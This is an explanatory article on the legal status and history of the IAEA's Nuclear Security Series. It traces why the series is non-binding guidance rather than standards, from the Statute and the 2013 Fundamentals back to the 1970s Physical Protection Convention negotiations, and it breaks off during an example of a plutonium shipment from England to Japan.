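# Why IAEA nuclear security documents are non-binding guidance rather than standards

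## What are the IAEA's nuclear security documents?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the civil use of nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It also advises governments on nuclear security, which means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate unauthorised acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. It publishes this advice in the numbered Nuclear Security Series, which it began in 2006 and describes as "non-binding international consensus guidance". A government does not break international law merely by disregarding one of these publications. The IAEA also issues documents that it calls standards, which cover accident prevention and radiation protection.

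The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957, and by September 2026 the Agency had 182 member states. All of them sit in the General Conference, which meets every year and gives each state one vote. The executive body, the Board of Governors, has 35 member states, according to the IAEA's guide to the Conference. The Board approves or endorses the Agency's main documents. It also appoints a Director General, with the Conference's approval, to run the staff for a four-year term.

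Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of any world region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects 22 more. States with large nuclear industries are therefore almost always on the Board when it considers a document on guarding nuclear plants. Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* traces the Board's growth from 23 members to 35. Twelve member states still belonged to no regional group in September 2026, which keeps them off the Board. Neither body legislates for member states. The General Conference may make recommendations to them, and the Statute requires the Agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

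### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear safety, nuclear security and safeguards address different risks at, for example, a research reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium and stores fresh fuel on site. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as a broken pipe that releases radiation into the neighbourhood. Nuclear security means stopping people from stealing the fuel, perhaps with an employee's help, or sabotaging the cooling system. The government that owns the reactor could also secretly take the fuel for a bomb. To detect this, the IAEA applies safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections that verify a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

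Older documents use the term "physical protection," which is narrower than "nuclear security." It means guarding material and facilities with barriers, guards, sensors and access rules. It leaves out much of what a government has to do about nuclear theft, such as watching its borders for smuggled material.

Safety and security both aim to keep radiation away from people, but the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series* page warns that a measure meant to improve one may weaken the other. For instance, an emergency exit that lets staff leave quickly can also help a thief escape.

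The Agency's role differs between the three fields. Article III of the Statute authorises it to administer safeguards and establish standards of safety, but gives it no matching authority for security. Article IX does make the Agency responsible for protecting material in its own possession against sabotage and forcible seizure. In 2024, according to the IAEA (2025), the Agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Safeguards inspectors at the research reactor would count the fuel but would not judge whether the fence could stop an intruder. Their work still helps security indirectly, because an operator that has to keep exact accounts will notice sooner when something is missing. Foreign experts examine the guards and alarms only if the government invites them to carry out an advisory peer review, which uses the Nuclear Security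 Series as its benchmark.

### Why a theft in one country endangers others

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside reactors. The IAEA sorts both materials into three categories by how much is in one place and how useful it would be for building a bomb, and recommends the strictest protection for Category I. The United States has copied the IAEA's table of these categories into its export regulations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Appendix M to Part 110*. Its main entries are as follows.

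| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | more than 500 g, less than 2 kg | more than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | more than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
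| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

"Unirradiated" matters because fuel that has been in a reactor core can be radioactive enough to injure anyone who tries to carry it off. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 5 kg means 25 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment but only about 5.6 kg at 90 per cent. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power station, enriched to a few per cent, is never above Category III, whatever the quantity. A small research reactor can therefore be a more attractive target than a large power plant.

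These are small amounts. As metal, 2 kg of plutonium would take up about a tenth of a litre. They are also well below the "significant quantity" the IAEA uses in safeguards, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. In an IAEA table that the NRC reproduces, the significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The strictest protection against theft therefore starts at a quarter of the significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. That margin makes sense if thieves can combine material stolen from several places.

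Material that fits in a bag can be carried out of the country where it was lost, and whoever ends up with it can choose the target. The attack may therefore harm a state that had no say in how the material was protected. A government that spends money on guards pays the full cost of protection that partly benefits other countries. Sabotage is a little different because the worst contamination would usually fall near the site, although fallout can cross borders too.

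Governments accept the point in principle. In the IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), they agreed that one state's nuclear security "might depend on the effectiveness of the nuclear security regimes in other States". Laura Holgate, a former vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, goes further in a foreword to Barrow, Bowen and colleagues' *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (2022). Holgate argues that every state has a stake in the practices of its "neighbours, allies, and rivals", because an incident anywhere would have consequences everywhere. Holgate also fully accepts that security is each state's own responsibility, and says present arrangements are tangled because of the tension between those two facts.

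### The four tiers of the series

The Nuclear Security Series runs from general principles down to technical detail. The top tier, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, is a single short document, the 2013 text just quoted (No. 20 in the series). It sets one objective, to protect people, property, society and the environment from the harm a nuclear security event could cause, and lists twelve "essential elements" of a national system. These include criminal penalties, the assessment of threats and likely targets, and plans for responding to an attack. The Fundamentals place responsibility for all of this entirely on the state. For material under a regulator's control, the document covers only civil uses, though governments may extend it to their military stocks.

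Recommendations come next and describe the measures that a state should take. The important one for bomb material is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). Specialists call it INFCIRC/225, the information circular number under which the Agency first issued it in 1975. The 2011 text is the fifth revision and number 13 in the series, and it contains the category table. Two companion documents cover other radioactive material, such as hospital sources, and material that is no longer under regulatory control.

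Implementing Guides, the third tier, explain how a state can carry out the Recommendations. *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (No. 27-G) does this for INFCIRC/225. Technical Guidance, the fourth tier, covers particular methods, such as those in *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (No. 17-T). The IAEA did not number or write the documents in tier order. INFCIRC/225 had existed for nearly four decades before the IAEA published the Fundamentals that now sit above it.

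The main readers are national regulators, police, customs and intelligence services, and the companies that build and run nuclear plants. Outside experts help the Agency's staff draft the documents. For the top three tiers, the staff also hold meetings open to interested member states and then give every member 120 days to comment. The Fundamentals went through two such meetings, in 2009 and 2010. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which reviews the series, approved the text in June 2012, and the Board endorsed it that September.

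The Agency is now revising the Fundamentals at a similar pace. Before agreeing to the revision, it held two meetings in 2022, each with more than 80 participants from over 40 states, and sent members a survey of 98 open-ended questions. The resulting plan, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), reports 26 new publications and seven revisions in the series since the Fundamentals appeared. It proposes only limited changes to the Fundamentals, chiefly clearer definitions and added text on subjects such as computer security and insider threats, with publication planned for 2029. State responsibility is still the first essential element in the outline.

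### Binding and non-binding instruments

An international instrument is binding when it creates a legal obligation for a state, normally through a treaty the state has joined, a contract between states, or a resolution of the United Nations Security Council. A state that fails to meet that obligation breaches international law, and other states can hold it to account. A non-binding instrument creates no legal obligation, even if governments have publicly promised to follow it.

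A legislature or regulator can make a non-binding IAEA text binding on companies by copying it into national law, as the United States did with the category table. The text still doesn't bind the country, which can normally change its own law without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

No single instrument covers the whole of nuclear security, as the IAEA acknowledges. The main ones, with the binding instruments first, are these:

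- Security Council resolutions 1373 (2001) and 1540 (2004) place binding duties on all UN members to act against terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.
- Safeguards agreements bind each state that has concluded one with the IAEA, and require it to account for its nuclear material.
- The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, or Physical Protection Convention, opened for signature in 1980 and binds 163 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, by the count of the NTI; its protection levels apply to civil material in international transport.
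- The 2005 Amendment to that convention, in force since May 2016, extends it to civil facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, as the IAEA summarises it, and binds the 138 parties listed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.
- The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, in force since 2007, binds its parties to treat the unlawful possession or use of radioactive material, and attacks on nuclear facilities, as crimes.
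- The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers sources such as those in medicine and industry, is a political commitment and creates no legal duties.
- The Nuclear Security Series, from the Fundamentals down, is non-binding.

Most of the documents on this list are binding, but the treaties do not specify how strong the protection at a given site must be. The material most dangerous to other countries therefore spends most of its life under rules that each country sets for itself. Suppose that the research reactor's fuel arrives by sea from abroad. During the voyage it falls under Annex I of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which sets levels of protection for each category, and a party may not import the fuel from a country outside the convention without assurances that the shipment will have that protection. Once the fuel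 reaches the reactor's store, where it may stay for years, Annex I no longer applies. If the country has joined the 2005 Amendment, it must protect the fuel, but its own government decides how many guards to post and how strong an attack they should be able to defeat, and no international inspector has a right to check.

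## What does "guidance" mean that "standard" does not?

Like its security guidance, the IAEA's safety standards are not binding on member states, although the word "standard" suggests that they are compulsory. Tonhauser, then head of the Agency's nuclear and treaty law section, wrote in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that governments may write the safety standards or the security recommendations into national law "at their own discretion", and that neither set of documents is legally binding on them. In the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), the two expert groups that advise the Director General on security and on safety also called both series voluntary, though they expect governments to base national legislation on them.

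A country that disregards the IAEA's safety requirements for reactors is therefore in much the same legal position as one that disregards INFCIRC/225. The texts differ in the legal authority behind them and in the level at which governments approve them.

### What the safety standards do bind

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute allows the Agency to adopt "standards of safety" for the "protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". Under the same clause, the Agency applies these standards to its own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment, services or information it has supplied. It can apply them to other operations only where governments ask.

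Suppose the research reactor's fuel had come through the Agency. Before approving the project, the Board would have had to consider whether its proposed health and safety standards were adequate, and the government would have signed an agreement with conditions. Under Article XII, the Agency could then require the operator to observe its health and safety measures and send inspectors to check. If the government failed to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Agency could suspend its help and take the fuel back. The Board would also have to report the breach to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. None of this would apply to a neighbour that bought identical fuel from a commercial supplier, unless it asked the Agency to apply the standards.

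Safety and security differ less than Article III suggests. According to Tonhauser, the Agency's own operations and the projects it assists also have to follow INFCIRC/225, under Articles IX and XI. Article IX clearly supports this for material in the Agency's own stores, which the Agency must protect against sabotage and seizure. Article XI, on assisted projects, has no clause on security, but it calls for "such other provisions as may be appropriate" in each project agreement, which Tonhauser may have had in mind. An assisted reactor therefore probably has to meet the security recommendations too, but the Agency has to impose that duty through the project agreement, whereas for safety it can rely on the Statute.

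Other organisations have made some safety standards binding on far more people than the Agency could reach through its own projects. The UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping use the IAEA's transport regulations in their rules on radioactive cargo, as Tonhauser explains, and so do the European agreements on carrying dangerous goods by road and rail. A company that flies a medical isotope abroad therefore follows rules that began as a non-binding IAEA text.

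The word "standards" had also been in the Statute for about thirty years before governments accepted any treaty on nuclear safety. The advisory groups recall that governments broadly regarded safety as a national matter in 1956, and continued to do so until the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Four safety conventions followed between 1986 and 1997. Governments that join a convention are bound by it, but the label on the IAEA's technical documents never bound them.

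Tonhauser concluded that non-binding texts sometimes do better than treaties. By 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, which the General Conference had adopted in 2003. In the same period, only ten states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and 47 joined the Physical Protection Convention. The comparison favours the Code, however, because sending the Director General a letter is much easier than ratifying a treaty. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had also been in force since 1996, so many interested states had presumably joined before 2003. The figures show that many governments will sign up to non-binding texts, but they don't measure how many then did what the Code recommends.

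### Does the Statute allow security standards?

Tonhauser found "no explicit reference" in the Statute to technical standards for nuclear security, and NTI (2019) noted that the term "nuclear security" does not appear in the text. Tonhauser made the same observation about nuclear energy, the Agency's work on power programmes. Documents in that area also usually take the form of recommendations, yet few governments would regard advice on planning a power station as a threat to national security. The gap in the Statute could therefore explain the weaker label even if governments had no special resistance to security rules, although such resistance remains possible.

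In a footnote to their 2023 report, however, the advisory groups argue that the Statute's reference to safety standards reflects "a broad concept to protect persons from unwanted radiation", and so does not stop the IAEA from addressing security. The wording of Article III.A.6 gives this some support. A release of radiation endangers "life and property" whether equipment failure or sabotage caused it, and the clause does not distinguish between causes. The English word "safety" also cannot settle the question alone, because the Statute is equally authentic in Spanish, which has one ordinary word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security.

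The rest of the Statute suggests the opposite. Article IX lists what the Agency needs for its own stores of nuclear material, with "physical safeguards" and "adequate health and safety measures" as separate items. It also names sabotage and forcible seizure. The drafters could evidently describe security in 1956, but they did so only for material in the Agency's possession. The advisory groups' claim is also limited, because the Agency can address a subject by running courses or publishing advice without having the authority to set standards and apply them to other people's operations.

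On balance, Tonhauser's reading fits the text better, but the opposing reading is arguable, and member states could adopt it. They could also remove the doubt by amending Article III. That would take a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, currently 122 of 182. The amendment would bind every member, including those that voted against it, although a state unwilling to accept it could leave the Agency.

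Some governments used to object more broadly that the Statute gave the Agency no mandate in nuclear security at all. Findlay (2014), in *Beyond Nuclear Summitry*, reports that the role was still contested, notably by Russia and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. In July 2013 ministers meeting in Vienna agreed that the Agency should play a major part in nuclear security, which Findlay thinks they could not have done a few years earlier. Russia's delegate joined the consensus, then immediately complained about references to disarmament and military material. The delegate also stressed that security was primarily the responsibility of states, which Findlay notes nobody disputed.

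The Agency's staff have answered such doubts without relying on Article III. At the General Conference in September 2012, India asked the secretariat to explain the scope of its mandate in nuclear security. According to IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2012), the director of the Office of Nuclear Security replied with a definition that the security advisory group had written in 2003, which included sabotage, and said it was the basis for the Office's work. Later in the same meeting, Spain opposed an Iranian proposal to mention industrial sabotage at nuclear facilities, arguing that preventing it was a national responsibility and outside the Agency's mandate. The Fundamentals give a fuller account of the legal basis, citing the Statute, resolutions of the Board, the General Conference and the United Nations, and the Agency's "established practices". Member states thus built up the security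 mandate through resolutions and practice over several decades, without changing Article III.

### Who chose the word "guidance"?

The Agency's earliest document on the subject, from March 1972, was titled *Recommendations for the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. INFCIRC/225 kept the word "recommendations" in 1975, and Tonhauser still used it for the security documents in 2009. By then the Agency had launched the Nuclear Security Series, whose name contains neither "standards" nor "guidance", whereas its safety equivalent is called the Safety Standards Series.

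The term "security standards" was still under consideration in 2009. That April the security advisory group and the Commission on Safety Standards, the expert body that oversees the safety series, set up a joint task force to consider how the two sets of documents should fit together. For the long term, it proposed a single "Commission on Safety and Security Standards". Director General Yukiya Amano took a different approach, and in March 2012 he told the Board of the decision to establish a Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2012* (2012). In the same report, the IAEA urged governments to join the committee and so contribute to "internationally agreed nuclear security guidance".

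This makes Amano the official who attached the word "guidance" to the committee, but none of these documents records a decision to prefer "guidance" to "standards" or names a government that insisted on it. In a later account of the committee's first ten years, the IAEA says the need for such a body became clear after the first "guidance publication" in 2006, but does not explain the term. Tonhauser was well placed to know why the Agency handled security documents differently, but wrote only that it did so "for various reasons". It is reasonable to suspect that governments wanted a word that sounded less like an instruction, given what they said elsewhere about national responsibility, but the record does not prove it.

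People outside the Agency use the terms loosely. NTI's *IAEA Nuclear Security Role* describes the Agency as setting "nuclear security standards" and counts INFCIRC/225 as the most important. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) asks that INFCIRC/225 remain a "guidance standard". NTI wants a text specific enough for regulators, operators and peer reviewers to interpret it the same way, but flexible enough for countries to apply it differently. It warns that without that detail, the document could look merely aspirational. This seems right, and it also means that the label matters less than the drafting, since a precise recommendation can give a reviewer a clearer benchmark than a vague standard.

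The procedures behind the two labels do differ. By 2009 the Agency had produced more than 200 safety standards through specialist committees under the Commission, whose 28 members it chose for technical competence. For security it relied on informal meetings of experts or working groups open to all members, and generally did not send the results to the Board. The gap has narrowed since the creation of the guidance committee, but the 2023 report still lists five committees and the Commission for safety, and one committee for security. More importantly, the Board approves the second tier of safety documents, the Safety Requirements, while the Deputy Director General in charge of safety and security approves their security counterparts, the Recommendations, on the committee's advice. INFCIRC/225 therefore lacks the Board's political endorsement, though avoiding another round of bargaining there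 may well have preserved some of its detail.

### A close reading of the Fundamentals

The Nuclear Security Fundamentals is the only security text that goes to the Board. Paragraph 1.4 makes security "entirely" the responsibility of the state, which "has to ensure" that its material and facilities are protected. This responsibility is a duty, so a government whose material goes missing cannot blame the Agency. It is also a prerogative, because if the responsibility is entirely the state's, nobody else shares in deciding what protection is adequate. Other governments cannot enforce the duty because the document is non-binding, but the prerogative needs no enforcement, since it describes what governments already do. The paragraph ends by saying that each state creates a regime "appropriate to that State", and it does not suggest that anyone else should judge whether the regime is appropriate.

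Paragraph 1.5 says that security in one state "might depend" on the regimes of others, but calls only for "appropriate international cooperation". It does not give a neighbouring country the right to obtain information about a particular site or to object to how its owner protects it.

Paragraph 1.14 limits the scope to civil uses, which excludes most of the material that could make a bomb. Findlay puts military stocks at about half of the world's plutonium and about 98 per cent of its highly enriched uranium.

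Essential Element 1 repeats that responsibility "rests with the State", but without "entirely". It concerns establishing and maintaining a national regime, so it emphasizes the state's duty more than its prerogative. Under the Fundamentals, however, states should apply all twelve elements only "insofar as reasonable and practicable". The research reactor's government could agree that it should assess threats and still decide that a larger guard force was impracticable on its budget, and the Fundamentals name no one who could overrule that decision.

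Similar wording is common in nuclear safety. In the Vienna Declaration of 2015, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed that older plants should receive "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Unlike the Fundamentals, the convention provides for periodic meetings where the parties review how they are carrying it out, so a government may have to explain to its peers what it considered impracticable.

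### What changed between the draft and the published text

An earlier version is in the files of the Japanese Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body. IAEA's *Fundamentals of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2010) is a draft with the revision number 17.04 and the date 13 September 2010. The Agency held its second open meeting on the text in August and September of that year, and afterwards sent a draft to every member for comment. Revision 17.04 is probably that draft or something close to it. A comparison with the published version shows these changes to the introduction:

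| Subject | Draft, September 2010 | Published text, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for security | "rests with the State" | "rests entirely with the State" |
| One state's reliance on the regimes of others | "depends on" | "might depend on" |
| What is increasingly needed | "international co-operation" | "appropriate international cooperation" |
| What Recommendations outline | what a regime "should do" | what a regime "should address" |
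| Help for countries with existing regimes | "strengthening" them | "reviewing and if necessary strengthening" them |

All these edits give governments more discretion. The editors also removed a "however". In the draft, that word directly followed the sentence on state responsibility and introduced the passage about terrorism and mutual dependence, so the second point qualified the first. The published text puts the two points in separate paragraphs, with the sentence about each state's "own" regime added between them.

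The foreword says that a panel of member-state representatives reviewed and resolved the comments, but it does not say which governments asked for which changes. Governments had already used the word "entirely" in their 2001 principles on physical protection. The 2010 draft was weaker than those principles, so the editors may have restored the agreed wording. The change from "depends" to "might depend" is harder to explain that way. It turns a statement of fact about nuclear theft into a possibility, and that fact was the main argument for giving other countries a say.

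The operative part changed much less on these points. Essential Element 1 is the same in both versions, and the draft already had the limit to civil material and the phrase "insofar as reasonable and practicable". The document left the decisions with governments even before the edits.

The guidance committee held its first meeting on 12–14 June 2012, with 53 participants from 40 member states. It approved the final text and set its terms of reference and working procedures. The text had already gone through two open meetings and a round of comments, so the new committee is unlikely to have changed it much.

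### One series or two?

The joint task force of 2009 wanted to go further than a shared commission and envisaged eventually merging the two series. It concluded that safety and security were equally important and that the procedures for approving documents should reflect this. According to IAEA slides (2012), the task force worked until 2011. In 2012 the Agency created a separate committee for security and a group of members to review drafts that concern both fields. Argentina indicated at that year's General Conference that it would have preferred a resolution on "integrating" safety and security activities to one on "coordination".

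The two advisory groups returned to the idea in 2023 and reported that the merger had not happened. They thought a common process would probably be more effective and use fewer resources, and recommended a long-term strategy for "a comprehensive series of international standards" covering both fields. They also asked for a single glossary, because the same terms have different meanings in the two series, which hinders cooperation. There is a good practical case for all of this, because one operator has to apply both sets of documents to the same building.

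A merger would also reopen questions that the present arrangement avoids. If security texts became standards, somebody would have to identify the article of the Statute that authorised them. If they followed the safety procedure, the Board would have to approve INFCIRC/225. Governments that accept detailed security advice from a technical committee might be less willing to endorse it formally as a standard.

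The guidance committee has preferred smaller steps. At its sixteenth meeting, it expressed interest in a single joint publication on the overlap between safety and security, according to an IAEA proposal. At its twenty-seventh, in 2025, members agreed to keep the two fields in "separate but coordinated" frameworks, according to the *Chair's report* (2025) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body. They also proposed joint sessions with the safety committees and listed topics for them. The Agency was already revising all four of its top security documents at the time, partly to make their terminology consistent.

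## Why did states refuse binding rules for domestic material in the 1970s?

When the IAEA first issued advice on physical protection, no multilateral treaty required a government to guard its nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars all other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, and requires those parties to accept IAEA safeguards on their civil programmes. Its drafters were mainly worried that governments would divert their own civil material.

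### The gap in safeguards

Bunn, who served on the American delegation that negotiated the NPT, writes in *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (2000) that safeguards inspectors have no instructions to check walls and fences, sensors that would detect a removal, staff clearances, or armed guards. The accounts that safeguards require give some indirect protection, but they reveal a theft only after the thieves have left, as Bunn and Steinhausler point out in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*. The NPT did not require even these accounts from the five nuclear-weapon states or from countries that stayed outside the treaty.

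The lack of binding rules for domestic material looks more like an oversight than a refusal. According to Bunn and Steinhausler, the drafters did not see nuclear terrorism as a significant threat. Bunn later regretted the omission. In *Establishing International Standards for Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, Jenkins (1998) quotes Bunn as saying he would have urged clauses requiring every party to pass laws on physical protection and to make trafficking in nuclear material a crime. Even with hindsight, Bunn proposed national laws in this remark and did not mention foreign inspection.

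### From a booklet to INFCIRC/225

IAEA staff began drafting guidelines in 1971 with consultants from governments, according to *The IAEA's Role in Promoting Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Facilities*, a 1978 article by Morawiecki, the staff member who coordinated the work. The Agency published the guidelines as a booklet in 1972. Government experts then reworked them over a series of meetings, and the Agency published the new text as INFCIRC/225 in September 1975. In March 1977 the Director General convened an advisory group with experts from all regions. The group defined the three categories of material more precisely, and the Agency published this revision in June 1977.

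The experts graded protection by category and paid particular attention to transport. In *Physically protecting nuclear materials in transport*, Ha-Vinh calls it probably the operation most vulnerable to attack. Shippers should keep journeys short, transfer the cargo as rarely as possible, avoid regular timetables and check that everyone involved is trustworthy. Before a shipment crosses a border, the governments concerned should agree on the point at which responsibility passes from the shipper to the receiver.

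The recommendations also went well beyond transport. According to the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the 1977 revision covers material in use or storage, makes no exception for domestic or military stocks, and includes provisions on sabotage. The treaty that governments negotiated over the next two years was much narrower. Experts could agree on a broad text partly because it was not binding. Morawiecki describes the recommendations as flexible guidelines, which some states used in writing their own regulations.

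Morawiecki also set out the principle that governments would later write into the Nuclear Security Fundamentals. Morawiecki wrote that responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely" with the state concerned, because such protection is part of keeping public order. The word "entirely" was missing from the 2010 draft of the Fundamentals, but it was in use at the Agency by 1978. Morawiecki added that other states may have a legitimate interest in how well a government provides this protection.

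### What French officials said in 1974

The best record of a government's objections in its officials' own terms predates the treaty talks. It is U.S. Embassy Paris' *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974), a secret cable that the US government declassified in 2005. The cable summarises a conversation from November 1974, when Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went to Paris to promote a conference of countries that exported nuclear technology. Physical security was one of the five topics on the American list. Iklé suggested improving the IAEA's "Grey Book", presumably the 1972 booklet, and setting physical security standards that the Agency might be able to verify.

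Bertrand Goldschmidt, who ran international affairs at the French atomic energy commission, had several objections:

- Multilateral steps could publicise the methods that protected nuclear installations, and nobody could keep information confidential at the IAEA.
- Inspection by the IAEA would intrude on the work of the police.
- Saboteurs were unlikely to get hold of weapons-grade material. It might be easier to steal one of the 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the whole concern seemed "a bit James Bondish and unrealistic".

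The foreign ministry's director of scientific affairs, de Nazelle, was more open to cooperation and mentioned the international effort against drug trafficking as a possible model. But de Nazelle said the French found it difficult to think in terms of multilateral structures, and the embassy judged the director "clearly hostile" to a structure that would both decide and apply rules.

France also had political and commercial reasons to object. It had stayed out of the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and it was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, to Pakistan and South Korea. Goldschmidt asked whether the United States was guilty of "commercial interference" in holding up a West German sale to the Soviet Union. An American proposal for common rules could easily look like an attempt to handicap competitors.

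The objections about secrecy and police powers apply mainly to inspection. A treaty could have required France to protect its plutonium stores to a stated level without making it disclose its methods or admit inspectors. These objections therefore help explain why the later treaty had no verification, but not why it left out domestic material. De Nazelle's hostility to multilateral rule-making explains that omission better, as does Goldschmidt's doubt about the threat, since a government that does not expect theft has little reason to accept obligations to prevent it. However, the cable is an American summary of talks about exports, and it does not show what France argued when the treaty negotiations began three years later.

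### Two years of argument about scope

The convention grew out of this American initiative, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the NPT's 1975 review conference endorsed the idea. In June 1977, the month of the revised INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's Director General sent all members an American draft of a convention on "nuclear facilities, material and transports". Bunn and Steinhausler write that the draft covered domestic use, storage and transport as well as international shipments.

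Thirty-six states met in Vienna from 31 October to 10 November 1977 to negotiate the convention, and 43 attended a second session in April 1978. At both sessions they made progress on legal and technical questions but could not agree on whether the convention should cover material in use or stored in national facilities, as the IAEA's *The Agency's Activities in the Area of Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* reported to the General Conference that July. The negotiators scheduled a special meeting on the question for September 1978 and set up a working group on scope, chaired by Willuhn of East Germany.

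The accounts of this dispute barely identify the states that opposed the American proposal. Jenkins calls them "other states", Bunn calls them "some of the negotiating countries", and Bunn and Steinhausler call them "important potential parties". The Final Act, the formal record that closed the negotiations, notes that certain delegations had reservations about particular provisions, but leaves the details to the meeting's documents and daily reports.

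The record is clearer for the European Community, which then had nine members, including France, West Germany and the United Kingdom. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection* (1979) summarises the instructions that the Community's Council of Ministers gave the Commission in September 1979 for the last round of talks. The Community would accept the scope only if it stayed as it was in the current draft, and only if states had to help one another after a theft just when the state concerned asked. The Commission's proposed amendment on the second point became the basis of the text that everyone accepted. If the scope in that draft was close to the final one, as seems likely, nine states with much of the world's civil nuclear industry had made the narrow version a condition of joining. This does not prove that they had blocked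 the American proposal in 1977.

European states also had to work out the European Community's part in the planned convention, on which the European Court of Justice ruled in November 1978. Members of the British Parliament wanted to know what powers the Commission would gain. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1979), Tony Benn, the energy secretary, said that the British government had "a clear responsibility" to protect material used, stored or transported in the United Kingdom. He added that the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention, and that the Commission's exact role was still undecided. A treaty covering domestic stores might therefore have involved the Community, as well as the IAEA, in questions about guarding British plants. That may have hardened European positions, but it cannot have caused the original deadlock, which was a year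 old when the Court ruled.

The United States also wanted limits. Jenkins reports that it objected to language that would have set standards for military material, while asking other countries to accept rules for their domestic civil stocks. The final text deals with both disputes in its preamble, which creates no duties. The preamble stresses the importance of protecting domestic material and records an understanding that military material "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection".

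### Why the narrow version won

NTI attributes the convention's narrow scope to states' position that physical protection was a domestic matter. Jenkins describes something closer to a postponement, in which governments agreed that international transport mattered most at the time and that they could consider domestic material later. The treaty offers support for both accounts. Article 16 provides for a review conference five years after the convention's entry into force, and the European Commission reported that most other participants also thought this important. But in its instructions, the Community stressed that the conference would not prejudge anybody's position. Under Article 2, nothing in the treaty beyond its express commitments affects "the sovereign rights of a State" over domestic use, storage and transport. Governments that only wanted more time would hardly have needed that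 provision, so at least some governments probably objected on principle.

States do not seem to have refused because they disagreed about the technical measures. Ha-Vinh notes that the convention's annexes reflect the 1977 recommendations, and Mangan and Kessler, of Sandia National Laboratories and the US State Department, describe that revision as the basis for the treaty's protection levels. The negotiators took advice that experts had written for all nuclear material and made part of it binding for a small share of that material. Some countries did accept binding levels at home. In February 1977, according to Morawiecki, Spain and Canada had each promised in a safeguards agreement to meet minimum levels for the material it covered. Such an agreement applied only to particular trade between partners who had chosen each other, whereas the American draft would have bound a government towards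 every other party and covered all its civil material.

### What the treaty required

Fifty-eight states and Euratom took part in the negotiations, which ended on 26 October 1979, and the convention opened for signature in March 1980. Article 3 requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure "as far as practicable" that civil material in international transport is protected at the levels in Annex I. Article 4 forbids a party to export material without assurances that it will be protected at those levels throughout the journey.

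Parts of the treaty do apply to domestic material. Parties must make theft, embezzlement and extortion of nuclear material serious crimes, wherever the material is, and must prosecute or extradite suspects. A Commonwealth commentary concludes that in domestic matters "it is mainly the penal provisions that apply". The duty to help recover stolen material also covers domestic thefts, and Ha-Vinh points out that any state may request this help, even one that has not joined the treaty.

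The convention does not provide for inspections. Under Article 6, a party need not provide information that would jeopardise its own security or the protection of the material, which addressed Goldschmidt's worry about secrecy. Article 14 requires each party to inform the IAEA of the laws it has passed to carry out the treaty, but Jenkins found in 1998 that most parties had not done so.

Governments were slow to accept even these limited duties. The treaty needed 21 ratifications and had ten by the end of January 1985. It entered into force in February 1987, so the review conference could not meet until 1992. The parties did not agree to extend the protection duties to domestic material until 2005.

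### Following one batch of plutonium

Bunn and Steinhausler give the example of plutonium returning to Japan from England, where a plant has separated it from used Japanese fuel. Suppose the batch weighs 100 kg, far above the 2 kg at which Category I begins, and both countries have joined the original convention. Article 1 defines international transport as beginning when the material leaves the shipper's facility and ending when it reaches the receiver's.

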